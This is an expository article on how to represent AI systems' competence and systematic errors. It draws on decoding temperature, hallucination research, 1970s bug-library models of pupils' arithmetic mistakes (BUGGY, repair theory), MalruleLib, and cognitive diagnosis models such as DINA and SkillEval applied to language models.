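# Representing an AI system's competence, including systematic errors and confident wrong answers

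## Missing knowledge, unstable answers and systematic error

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually ends in a score, the share of questions that the system answered correctly. The score measures how often the system errs but not why. Researchers in education, psychology and machine learning have therefore built more detailed ways to represent competence, but most of these have particular trouble with a wrong answer that a system gives every time with high confidence. A wrong answer that recurs predictably is a systematic error. When a wrong rule or belief produces it, many writers speak of a misconception, though they disagree about what would count as a misconception in a machine.

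An example illustrates what a score doesn't show. Suppose someone asks two systems whether 1900, 2000, 2023, 2024, 2100 and 2200 are leap years. In the Gregorian calendar, leap years are those divisible by four, except for century years that aren't divisible by 400, so only 2000 and 2024 are leap years.

One system guesses yes or no at random for each year and can expect to get three of the six right. The other applies the simpler rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year. It answers "no" for 2023 and "yes" for the rest, so it also gets three right (2000, 2023 and 2024) and is wrong about 1900, 2100 and 2200.

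Anyone who knows the simpler rule can predict its three errors. The guesser has a 1 in 64 chance of making exactly those errors, and a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing so twice in a row. An evaluator who keeps the individual answers as well as the total therefore needs very little data to tell the two systems apart. The total also depends heavily on which years the evaluator picks. The rule-follower scores six out of six on 2023 to 2028 but zero on 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200, 2300 and 2500, while the guesser averages about half on both sets.

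The problem is worse if users rely on the systems' stated confidence. Suppose each system states a probability that its answer is right. An honest guesser states 50%. The rule-follower states 100% every time but is right half the time, so its calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) is very poor. A user who trusted the more confident system would pick the rule-follower, and asking it the same question repeatedly wouldn't reveal its errors.

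### How a language model produces an answer

Asking twice is the obvious way to catch a guesser, but with a language model the result depends on a setting. A language model continues text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the token probability, and a procedure then chooses one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities, after a parameter called temperature has reshaped them. At temperature $T$ a token with original probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

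$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 when asked about 1900. It answers "yes" in 80% of samples at temperature 1, 94% at 0.5 and 67% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. A user at temperature zero would see the same wrong answer every time and might take it for a fixed belief, although the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2.

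So "consistently wrong" means little unless the sampling procedure is specified. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as self-consistent only if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all agree in meaning with the greedy answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) calls a model consistently incorrect when it gives the same wrong response in at least half of 30 samples at temperature 1. The model with the 80/20 split would meet the 15-sample test about 40% of the time at temperature 0.5, but only 3.5% of the time at temperature 1. It would almost always meet the 30-sample test.

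### Four sources of a wrong answer

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. Researchers call such factually wrong outputs hallucinations. Kalai's birthday can't be inferred from other people's, so a model that has not stored the date can only guess. According to their theory, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. They also explain that models keep guessing after further training because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score.

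A model that lacks a piece of knowledge usually gives varying answers when asked the same question repeatedly, but not always. If it has no information about a date, it might default to 1 January every time, and the repetition alone would make its ignorance look like belief.

A model's answers can also be unstable even when it is able to produce the correct one. Orgad and colleagues asked trivia questions 30 times each. Some questions got the correct answer nearly every time. Others got a correct and an incorrect answer at similar rates, a category they call "two competing". The result of a single trial on such a question is largely chance.

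A model may also fail to use knowledge it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In one of their examples, a model may correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They count a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it in at least five of eight samples when given the passage that precedes it in the original article. They count it as known only if the model also passes four ordinary questions, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models of late 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering without reasoning step by step first.

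Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since one success is enough for a fact to count as "encoded" and one failure in four stops it from counting as "known". But the definitions don't explain all of it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded on the forward questions alone, and 74% on the reversed questions.

The remaining source of error is a wrong rule or belief, such as the leap-year rule, that the system applies as it would a right one. Education researchers call such a rule a mal-rule or a bug, and in the 1970s a program named BUGGY represented pupils' subtraction mistakes this way. A single false statement can have a similar effect if the model learned it from its training data. Kalai and colleagues list such copied falsehoods, including conspiracy theories, as a cause of error separate from missing facts.

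The table sets out what each source predicts in its pure form.

| Source of the error | Same question again | Same question rephrased | Related question | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge absent | Answers scatter, unless there is a default guess | Answers scatter | Answers scatter | Supply the information |
| Answer unstable | Right and wrong answers both appear | A similar mixture, perhaps in other proportions | No pattern in the errors | Resample and take the commonest answer |
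| Knowledge present but not used | Often the same failure | May turn right if the new form restores access | Right by some routes, wrong by others | Rephrase, or allow reasoning first |
| Wrong rule or belief applied | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer | Wrong wherever the rule departs from the truth, right elsewhere | Correct the rule |

Real errors don't always fit neatly into one of these categories. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1. The variation looks like instability, but choosing among those ten answers would not have helped, because all of them were wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a poor model of the task, since DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spells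 the word out and gets 1.

"Rephrase" must also be read broadly, to cover more than a change of wording. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. Reversed questions were harder than forward ones, but not when the answer was offered among several options. When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

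Of the three tests, the related question is the most useful for identifying a wrong rule. A default guess and a false belief can both persist when a question is repeated or reworded, but only a rule lets us predict that the model will get 2300 wrong and 2400 right. The method of Calderon and colleagues is useful for separating storage from recall, but it would miss this pattern because it grades each question by the proportion of correct responses. A model that returns one false name eight times gets the same grade as one that returns eight different false names.

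### Why equal scores can need different remedies

The guesser has no rule to unlearn, so giving it the full calendar rule should be enough. The rule-follower already has a rule that works for most years, so new information helps only if it replaces that rule where the two conflict. Telling it that 2028 is a leap year doesn't help, because its rule already gives that answer.

Resampling separates the cases even more clearly. Suppose an unstable system answers a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time. A majority vote over five independent samples is right 84% of the time. If the system is right only 30% of the time, the vote is right just 16% of the time. Voting leaves the guesser at 50%. The rule-follower still gets 1900 wrong in every sample, so anyone who takes agreement between samples as a sign of confidence will be more misled than before.

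The case of unused knowledge rests on a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied this distinction to machines. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb, while an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Someone who sees only the failure cannot tell whether the speaker lacks the knowledge or has it and did not use it.

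A model can also fail at a task it has the competence to do. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) compare a knowledgeable student who fails an exam from anxiety with one who passes by cheating. They argue that researchers doubt a language model's successes much more readily than its failures. One of their examples is an experiment by Hu and Frank on grammar. When asked whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, a model may choose the wrong one even though it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating the probabilities as the model's competence and the prompted answer as its performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that a single success or failure is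 not enough to establish whether a model has a capacity.

The rule-follower doesn't fit this scheme well. Firestone describes competence as the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. "Divisible by four" is an internal rule, and the rule-follower applies it without interference when it gives the wrong answer about 1900. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. By that definition, the rule-follower and the guesser both lack competence on century years, so the definition doesn't distinguish them. A representation that records only whether a system has the right knowledge, and whether it shows that knowledge, cannot record a wrong rule.

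### Looking inside the model

A language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can also provide evidence about whether its answers are correct. A researcher with access to them can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as correctness. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on four models of seven and eight billion parameters, which were small even at the time. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For one of the models, Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe scored 0.85 on trivia questions, against 0.75 for the best method based on token probabilities. They then used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some of the categories where the model seldom or only sometimes gave the right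 answer, which suggests that the model held information its output did not reflect.

Probes that Orgad and colleagues trained to recognise the type of error were weaker where they would be most useful, on questions that repeatedly drew the same wrong answer. They scored only 0.59 to 0.67 on these, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 on questions that drew many different answers. Probes trained on one kind of task also seldom beat token probabilities on another.

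A probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers use steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. If pushing the activations in one direction reliably turns wrong answers into right ones, that direction plays some part in producing the answer, though the vector may also disturb other things.

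### Do the errors have a pattern?

All this effort assumes that a system's errors follow a pattern, which Schneier and Sanders (2025) dispute in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay for IEEE Spectrum. They argue that human mistakes cluster. A person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Language models, they write, err "without any clustering around particular topics", are as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and are just as confident when they are wrong. If Schneier and Sanders are right, a profile of a system's strengths and weaknesses by topic would predict little, and its confidence would give no warning of errors. They suggest, among other things, asking the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers. This helps when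 a system's answers are unstable, but not when it follows a wrong rule.

Other findings, however, suggest that errors follow patterns. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) reported that wrong answers on multiple-choice tests were "not randomly distributed" and were correlated across models. Calderon and colleagues found that recall fails more often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the facts it had encoded from the most visited Wikipedia pages, and 63.3% of those it had encoded from the least visited. Schneier and Sanders themselves mention some patterns, such as models favouring familiar names and losing track of the middle of long documents.

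These claims concern different things. Schneier and Sanders deny that errors cluster by topic, Bradley compares models with one another, and Calderon and colleagues sort facts by how often people look them up. An evaluator who grouped the rule-follower's answers under "calendar" would see three right and three wrong, much as for the guesser, and might well call the errors random. Grouping the answers by whether the year ends a century would reveal the pattern.

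## BUGGY: subtraction mistakes as faulty rules

A teacher looking at a page of wrong sums usually has no rule in mind, unlike someone who sorts the leap-year answers by century. In the 1970s, researchers building computer tutors tried to write programs that could find the rule behind such mistakes.

### What an overlay model leaves out

A tutoring program needs a record of what its pupil knows. In 1977 Ira Goldstein, who was working on computer coaches, gave the name "overlay model" to the common approach of the time, which was to list an expert's skills and mark the ones the pupil had shown. In this model, the expert's skills form a set $E$, the pupil's skills are a subset $P \subseteq E$, and every error comes from a skill in $E$ that is missing from $P$.

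Three pupils who cannot borrow may get 52 − 17 wrong in three different ways. The first takes the 2 from the 7 and writes 45. The second writes a zero in the units column and gets 40, and the third leaves that column blank. An overlay model has the same entry for all three, "borrowing: absent". The entry is true, but a teacher can't use it to predict what any of them will write next.

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) proposed describing a pupil by how their knowledge deviates from the expert's, as well as by which parts of it they lack. Tutoring researchers came to call this a perturbation model and its catalogue of faulty rules a bug library.

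One boy's work shows why they thought it necessary. When a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and threw away the units digit. For 2975 + 1828 he worked out 5 + 8 = 13 and wrote 1, then 7 + 2 = 9, then 9 + 8 = 17 and wrote 1, then 2 + 1 = 3. His answer was 3191 instead of 4803. For much of a school year his teacher believed that he did arithmetic at random. This sum came from a word problem, and because the teacher saw only the result, she or he concluded that the boy had trouble with word problems too. Brown and colleagues found the same mistake in his multiplication.

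### A correct procedure with a step replaced

Brown and colleagues represented such a pupil with what they called a procedural network, which breaks a skill into small procedures that call one another, such as "subtract a column", "borrow" and "look up 12 − 7". Each procedure has a correct version and, on average, two or three faulty ones. Running the network with a faulty version switched in produces the answers that a pupil with that bug would give on any problem. To diagnose a pupil, the program tries out the faulty versions and keeps those that reproduce the pupil's answers.

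In one common bug, the student subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger, whichever is on top. For 52 − 17 this gives 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4, so 45. For 503 − 248 it gives 8 − 3 = 5, 4 − 0 = 4 and 5 − 2 = 3, so 345.

Another bug affects only borrowing. The pupil adds ten to the column that needs it but forgets to take one from the next column. That pupil also gets 45 for 52 − 17, since 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4.

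| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller from larger | Borrow without reducing the next column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 17 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 52 − 18 | 34 | 46 | 44 |
| 503 − 248 | 255 | 345 | 365 |

A teacher who has seen only the answer 45 therefore needs another problem to tell the two rules apart. It must require borrowing, which 58 − 17 does not. In a borrowing column where the lower digit exceeds the upper by $d$, one rule writes $d$ and the other writes $10 - d$. They agree only when $d = 5$, which is true of five of the 45 digit pairs that force a borrow. Changing 17 to 18 in the original problem makes $d = 6$, so the rules give different answers.

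People are not good at choosing such problems. BUGGY was a game in which trainee or practising teachers questioned a simulated pupil. They could set any sums they liked, and once they thought they had found the bug, they had to answer five new problems as the pupil would. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13 and guessed that whenever a column came to more than 9, the pupil added the digits of its total (7 + 5 = 12, and 1 + 2 = 3). The team tested this on 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, which resemble the original problem, and was satisfied. Then the program set 21 + 39. The team's rule gives 51, but the pupil's answer was 15. Adding all the digits, regardless of column, gives 15 and also fits the earlier answers.

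Brown and colleagues wrote a routine that worked out which bugs were still possible and looked for problems that would distinguish between them. They dropped it because a simpler generator already produced good test problems, so the routine added too little to justify how slow it was.

Bugs can also occur together. Suppose a pupil forgets to carry and also believes that 8 + 7 is 17. For 28 + 17 (correctly 45), forgetting to carry gives 35 and the wrong addition fact gives 47, but the pupil writes 37, which neither bug alone would produce. A library of 100 single bugs allows 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. DEBUGGY, a later diagnostic program from the same group, narrowed the search by keeping the single bugs that explained at least some of the wrong answers, then combining them.

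Working tutoring systems later used bug libraries. Alkhatlan and Kalita (2018), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, describe "cognitive tutors" that compare each step of a pupil's work with both correct and buggy rules and respond immediately. They report that these systems take a team of specialists to build, and that the cost has limited their use.

### Where bugs come from

A catalogue doesn't explain why pupils have these bugs and not others. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) suggested that a bug often comes from a pupil's attempt to get past a difficulty. They wrote subtraction as a dozen short rules and deleted one to represent something the pupil had forgotten or never learned. Following the remaining rules often leads to an impasse, a step the pupil believes is impossible. The pupil then improvises a repair and continues.

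If the rule for borrowing is missing, the units column of 52 − 17 calls for 2 − 7. Brown and VanLehn list four repairs for this impasse, and each gives a different bug.

| Repair | Name of the bug | Result for 52 − 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the column | Blank-Instead-of-Borrow | 4 in the tens column, nothing in the units |
| Give up on the problem | Doesn't-Borrow | No answer |
| Swap the two digits | Smaller-From-Larger | 45 |
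| Go back to counting (two apples, take away seven, leaves none) | Zero-Instead-of-Borrow | 40 |

These match the three pupils whom the overlay model could not tell apart, plus a fourth who gives up. All four lack the same knowledge, but their wrong answers differ because they make different repairs.

The theory has to produce the bugs pupils have without producing absurd ones that no pupil would have. With three deletions and four repairs, Brown and VanLehn generated eleven procedures, eight of which they had seen in pupils' work. To exclude absurd cases, they added "critics", which reject a repair if the result looks wrong. One critic rejects repairs that leave a gap inside an answer. It removed an absurd procedure but also Blank-Instead-of-Borrow, which real pupils do show. They accepted the loss and acknowledged other faults in their method of generating incomplete procedures. In *Arithmetic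 Procedures are Induced from Examples* (1985), VanLehn later argued that pupils mostly learn procedures by generalising from worked examples rather than by being told. That would explain some of the gaps in their procedures. For example, a class that has just done a long run of borrowing problems may conclude that subtraction always involves borrowing.

Repair theory also offers an explanation for why pupils' bugs change. VanLehn wrote in 1990 that bugs in pupils, "unlike bugs in computer programs, are unstable" (quoted in *Repair Theory*, an entry on the Instructional Design website). Pupils switch back and forth between bugs, which he called bug migration. On his account, the pupil picks different repairs for the same incomplete procedure. A pupil who writes 45 on Monday and 40 on Wednesday may have had the same gap in their procedure on both days.

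This complicates the idea that repeating a test distinguishes a faulty rule from an unstable answer. A teacher who repeated the test would see the answers vary and might blame carelessness. But if the theory is right, the errors occur only in columns that need borrowing, and they come from a short list.

### Could a large enough library fit anything?

By 1980 the group had run its programs on several thousand pupils' tests. Brown and VanLehn reported that the library accounted for "a substantial number of student errors" and that new bugs had become rare. The quoted phrase does not specify how many errors the library failed to explain. Brown and VanLehn accepted that pupils also make slips, which are unintended errors they would not repeat.

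If researchers add a bug to the library whenever they find an answer it can't explain, the library may end up explaining everything. Brown and VanLehn raised this worry themselves in *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*. They called the catalogue an "extensional, ad hoc theory" because it lists bugs in advance, in a language that they had deliberately made as powerful as they could. *Repair Theory* similarly argues that when a rival model of subtraction reproduces a pupil's errors by editing a correct procedure, this may only show how flexible the editing language is.

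They replied that a bug has to predict the digits of a pupil's answers, as well as which problems will go wrong, across a whole test. As a rough illustration, if the library and its combinations offer 5,000 candidate rules, and their answers to a given problem are spread evenly over 100 possible numbers, about 50 rules will match any single wrong answer by luck. On average, only 0.5 will match two wrong answers and 0.005 will match three. Real bugs tend to produce the same few plausible numbers, so the number of chance matches would fall more slowly, but a chance match across a long test is still unlikely.

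Predicting answers to new problems is a stricter test than matching old ones, because nobody can choose the rule to suit answers that don't exist yet. BUGGY required its players to make such predictions. But bug migration weakens the test. A pupil who switches repairs will break the prediction even if the diagnosis of the gap was right, and a theory that allows any of four answers per column is much easier to satisfy than one that predicts a single answer. Prediction therefore works best as a test for pupils whose bugs are stable.

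### MalruleLib: testing whether language models can follow a pupil's rule

Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026), in *MALRULELIB*, extended the bug library well beyond subtraction. They collected 101 faulty rules, or malrules, from 67 publications on pupils' errors, covering topics from whole-number arithmetic to early algebra. Each malrule is a small program paired with a correct version, and both output their steps. A third program generates problems from templates, constrained so that the malrule has an effect. The 498 templates average about five per malrule, and many turn a bare calculation into a word problem. For instance, the rule $\sqrt{a^2+b^2} = a + b$ appears in an algebraic function and in a question about the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 north, where it gives 11 instead of about 8.54.

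Chen and colleagues tested nine open language models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, on three kinds of task: solving problems correctly, applying a malrule described in words, and using one of a pupil's wrong answers to predict that pupil's answer to another problem. In the prediction task, the two problems came from either the same template or different ones, and the prompt included either the pupil's answer alone or the working as well. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the specific wrong answer that the malrule produces.

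| Task (% correct) | Average of nine models | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 65.7 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 63.8 |
| Apply a malrule from its description | 32.3 | 48.8 | 17.4 | 6.7 |
| Predict, same template, answer only | 56.1 | 77.1 | 61.1 | 25.3 |
| Predict, different template, answer only | 40.5 | 56.9 | 39.1 | 17.7 |
| Predict, different template, with working | 46.5 | 60.9 | 34.6 | 29.4 |

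The three models in the table solve the problems almost equally well but differ greatly in how well they predict a pupil's mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B, the best solver of the nine at 70.4%, predicted only 34.6% of answers across templates from an answer alone, while the much smaller gpt-oss-20b predicted 53.6%. A model can evidently solve the problems correctly and still fail to follow a pupil's faulty method. Every model also did worse when the template changed, which suggests that part of its success on similar problems came from copying a surface pattern.

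Descriptions helped less than examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "distribute the square root" doesn't specify exactly where to apply the mistake, and that training pushes models to correct errors rather than reproduce them. Models did better on average when they saw the pupil's working, though Qwen3-4B did worse.

A solving rate of 65% on school mathematics is surprisingly low for a model like gpt-oss-120b, so unclear problems or strict answer matching may account for some of the failures. The prediction task can also be impossible to do reliably from the answer alone. Chen and colleagues give 561 − 526 = 45 as an example of borrowing without reducing the next column, but taking the smaller digit from the larger also gives 45. A model given only this answer cannot determine whether the same pupil would write 124 or 184 for 408 − 384, another of their examples. The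 working shows that the pupil computed 11 − 6 rather than 6 − 1. Some of the benefit of showing the working may come from removing such ambiguities.

### Choosing the follow-up question

Writing malrules by hand is slow. In *Learning to Make Mistakes*, Ross and Andreas (2025) had a language model propose them instead. The model generates a plausible wrong answer, infers a misconception that would explain it, and then simulates a pupil with that misconception. If the simulated pupil arrives at the same wrong answer, the example gets more weight in training. They report improvements of up to 9% in simulating pupils' answers and 15% in inferring misconceptions, measured against labels written by teachers. This check can reject misconceptions that don't reproduce the wrong answer, but it can't choose between two that do, such as the two subtraction rules that both produce 45.

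*Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) addresses the problem that different faulty rules can produce the same wrong answer. A pupil who writes $(-2)^2 = -4$ may be squaring first and adding the minus sign afterwards, or multiplying the base by the exponent. If these are the only possible rules and are equally likely, any diagnosis from that one answer will be wrong half the time. A language model that reasons about the answer at length does no better, because its reasoning adds no information about the pupil.

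They propose keeping a set of candidate rules, including the correct one, and searching for a small change to the problem that makes each rule give a different answer. For $(-3)^2$, the correct answer is 9, the sign mistake gives −9 and the multiplication mistake gives −6. The question $(-2)^3$ would be a bad choice because a pupil with the sign mistake would correctly answer −8, and a tutor might conclude that the earlier error was a slip. If no suitable question exists, or the pupil's reply fits none of the candidates, the system should ask for more evidence or call in a teacher.

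Such coincidences are fairly common with small whole numbers. For one type of equation with fractions, Xu and Yu found that two of their faulty rules gave the same wrong answer in 12 of 54 combinations of small numbers. No evidence yet shows that the method works with pupils. Xu and Yu withdrew their performance tables after finding that a script had filled in the numbers instead of calculating them, and they have not run their planned classroom study. Their examples are still easy to check by hand, and they bring back the question-splitting idea that Brown and colleagues set aside in 1977.

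### When the learner is a language model

All these systems model pupils' errors. In MalruleLib the language model has the tutor's role, so when it predicts 345 for 503 − 248, it may be right about the pupil and also able to give the correct answer, 255. A low score doesn't show that the model has a misconception either. To look for malrules in the model itself, an evaluator would have to ask it for correct answers and compare its errors with each malrule's answers. Chen and colleagues' problems would suit this, since each comes with the malrule's answer.

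A suspected rule is easier to test in a language model than in a pupil. Follow-up questions take up a pupil's time and may teach the pupil something, which changes what the tutor is trying to measure. A model can answer thousands of new problems, each in a separate conversation with no memory of the others.

The library of faulty rules is harder to apply to language models. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a network can only represent misunderstandings of steps it includes. If transcription isn't one of the steps, the program can't diagnose a pupil who misreads his own 9s as 7s. MalruleLib's rules come from studies of people, and a language model may not subtract column by column. Studies of children would not have found a mistake like DeepSeek-V3's token-related miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It is also unclear what would correspond to a pupil's impasse on 2 − 7, since a language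 model always has probabilities for a next token, and its answers may vary simply because of the sampling temperature.

A bug library also doesn't record how confident a pupil is in an answer. A pupil who is certain that 503 − 248 is 345 gets the same diagnosis as one who strongly suspects a mistake. For a language model, an evaluator could measure confidence by recording the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer the rule predicts on each problem, such as 345 for this one.

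## Cognitive diagnosis: skills and misconceptions as hidden traits

A bug library has to reproduce a pupil's answers digit by digit, so a few careless slips can spoil a correct diagnosis. Cognitive diagnosis models, which come from psychometrics (the statistics of mental tests), allow for slips and lucky guesses. They treat each skill as a hidden trait that a person either has or lacks, and estimate which skills the person has from a whole set of answers. Since 2025, researchers have fitted such models to the answers of thousands of language models.

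### From answers to skills

The analyst begins with a table called a Q-matrix. It has a row for each question and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the question needs the skill and a 0 where it doesn't. *Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) traces the idea to 1983 work by the psychometrician Kikumi Tatsuoka. Many later studies use her questions on subtracting fractions. One question, 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, needs four skills: subtracting the numerators, reducing the result to lowest terms, separating whole numbers from fractions, and borrowing from a whole number.

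A widely used model called DINA (for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") assumes that a question needs every skill marked in its row. As *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) explains, strength in one skill can't make up for the lack of another. Let $\alpha_{ik}$ be 1 if person $i$ has skill $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $q_{jk}$ be the Q-matrix entry for question $j$. Then

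$$\eta_{ij} = \prod_k \alpha_{ik}^{q_{jk}}, \qquad P(\text{right}) = (1 - s_j)^{\eta_{ij}}\, g_j^{\,1-\eta_{ij}}.$$

The product $\eta_{ij}$ is 1 only if the person has all the skills the question needs. The chance of a right answer is then $1 - s_j$, where $s_j$ is the slip rate. If any needed skill is missing, the chance is the guess rate $g_j$.

Suppose a test covers two skills, subtracting numerators and borrowing. The question 5/7 − 2/7 needs only subtracting numerators. Filling the gap in 3 1/4 = 2 + ?/4 needs only borrowing, and 3 1/4 − 1 3/4 needs both (ignoring the final simplification). The slip rate is 0.1 and the guess rate is 0.2 for every question. A pupil gets 5/7 − 2/7 right and the other two wrong.

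| Skills the pupil has | 5/7 − 2/7 | 3 1/4 = 2 + ?/4 | 3 1/4 − 1 3/4 | Chance of right, wrong, wrong | Probability of this profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.128 | 18% |
| Subtracting only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.576 | 79% |
| Borrowing only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 2% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 1% |

The middle columns give the chance of a right answer to each question. If the four profiles were equally likely beforehand, dividing each profile's chance by the total (0.729) gives the last column. The pupil can probably subtract numerators but not borrow. In practice the analyst has to estimate the slip and guess rates, together with everyone's skills, from a large table of answers.

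DINA's all-or-nothing rule is a strong assumption. A related model, DINO, instead assumes that any one of the listed skills is enough. *Comparison among cognitive diagnostic models for the TIMSS 2007 fourth grade mathematics* (Yamaguchi and Okada, 2018) fitted a range of models to pupils' answers from seven countries. Cognitive diagnosis models fitted better than models with a single ability score, but neither DINA nor DINO was among the best. Models in which each skill contributes separately generally fitted better.

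The estimates of slips, guesses and skills also all depend on a correct Q-matrix, as *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* (2011) stresses. Experts usually write the matrix by hand, which is slow, so researchers have begun to give the job to language models. Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, had four models do this for 11 of the fraction questions. The average overlap with the experts' matrix was 0.877 when a model wrote the matrix directly, and 0.809 when it solved each problem and labelled its steps with skills. The results varied from run to run, and the paper cites a study by Kim in which asking the same model for a new matrix changed many test-takers' skill profiles.

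### SkillEval: a hundred skills and 3,811 models

In the largest application to AI so far, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (*SKILLEVAL*, 2026) fitted a system called SkillEval to 3,811 language models and 9,523 questions. The questions come from five benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), BBH (varied reasoning puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about stories) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

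To build the Q-matrix, they had GPT-4o-mini list the skills each question needs. This produced 13,276 different phrases, which they grouped by meaning into 100 clusters, such as "quadratic formula" and "truthfulness of nested statements". Three engineers then checked 780 question-skill pairs and accepted 83.6% of them by majority vote. The engineers judged only whether each listed skill was necessary, so the check would not reveal skills missing from the list.

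SkillEval replaces DINA's yes-or-no skills with levels between 0 and 1. A neural network compares these levels with a question's difficulty and outputs the chance of a right answer. Arda and colleagues constrained the network so that raising a skill can never lower that chance.

They tested the system on held-out answers. It ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 81.7% of the time when its training data included other models' answers to the same questions, and 72.2% of the time when the questions were entirely new. A much simpler model, which gives each language model a single ability score and fits two numbers to each question, reached 86.2% on the questions in the training data, so the hundred skills weren't needed to predict those answers. The simpler model can't predict answers to new questions because it has no numbers for them.

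The skill estimates also overlap heavily with ordinary scores. Arda and colleagues measured how well a model's estimated skill level tracked its accuracy on new questions that use that skill. After they removed the effect of overall accuracy, the average correlation was 0.35. Some of this came from differences between whole benchmarks, because randomly reassigning skills to questions within each benchmark still gave 0.22. When they removed the effect of accuracy on each of 38 subtasks, the correlation fell to 0.02. A table of scores by subtask would therefore hold nearly the same information as the skill estimates.

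The profiles do have practical uses. Picking the model with the best predicted chance of answering each question correctly gave 65.7% right answers, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest model. The system can also profile a new model with fewer questions by choosing each one based on the answers so far. After 20 questions chosen this way, its estimates of benchmark scores were about as accurate as after 100 random ones. These gains depend on having similar questions in training. When Arda and colleagues left MuSR and IFEval out of training entirely, the predictions for those two benchmarks combined were no better than chance.

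Two of the new questions combine skills. The BBH question, about people trading books, requires a solver to follow a sequence of events and keep track of who holds what. The two skills listed for the IFEval question are keeping to a word count and adapting a dialogue in Urdu.

| Question (% of models right) | Both skills | Events or word count only | Trades or Urdu only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
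| Book trading (BBH) | 74 | 33 | 22 | 10 |
| Word count and Urdu (IFEval) | 93 | 97 | 42 | 12 |

The book-trading question is close to DINA's "and" rule, with a slip rate of 0.26. But DINA would give the last three groups the same guess rate, and their success rates ranged from 10% to 33%, so having one of the two skills evidently helps. The IFEval question is closer to DINO, at least for models that can keep to a word count.

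Arda and colleagues also report that on 723 of 1,905 test questions, the strongest model failed but at least one model with at most 13 billion parameters succeeded. They take this as a reason to choose the model question by question. The strongest model failed about 732 of the 1,905 questions, so at least one small model correctly answered nearly every question it missed. With thousands of models in the pool, many of these correct answers could be due to luck.

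### Fitting DINA itself to language models

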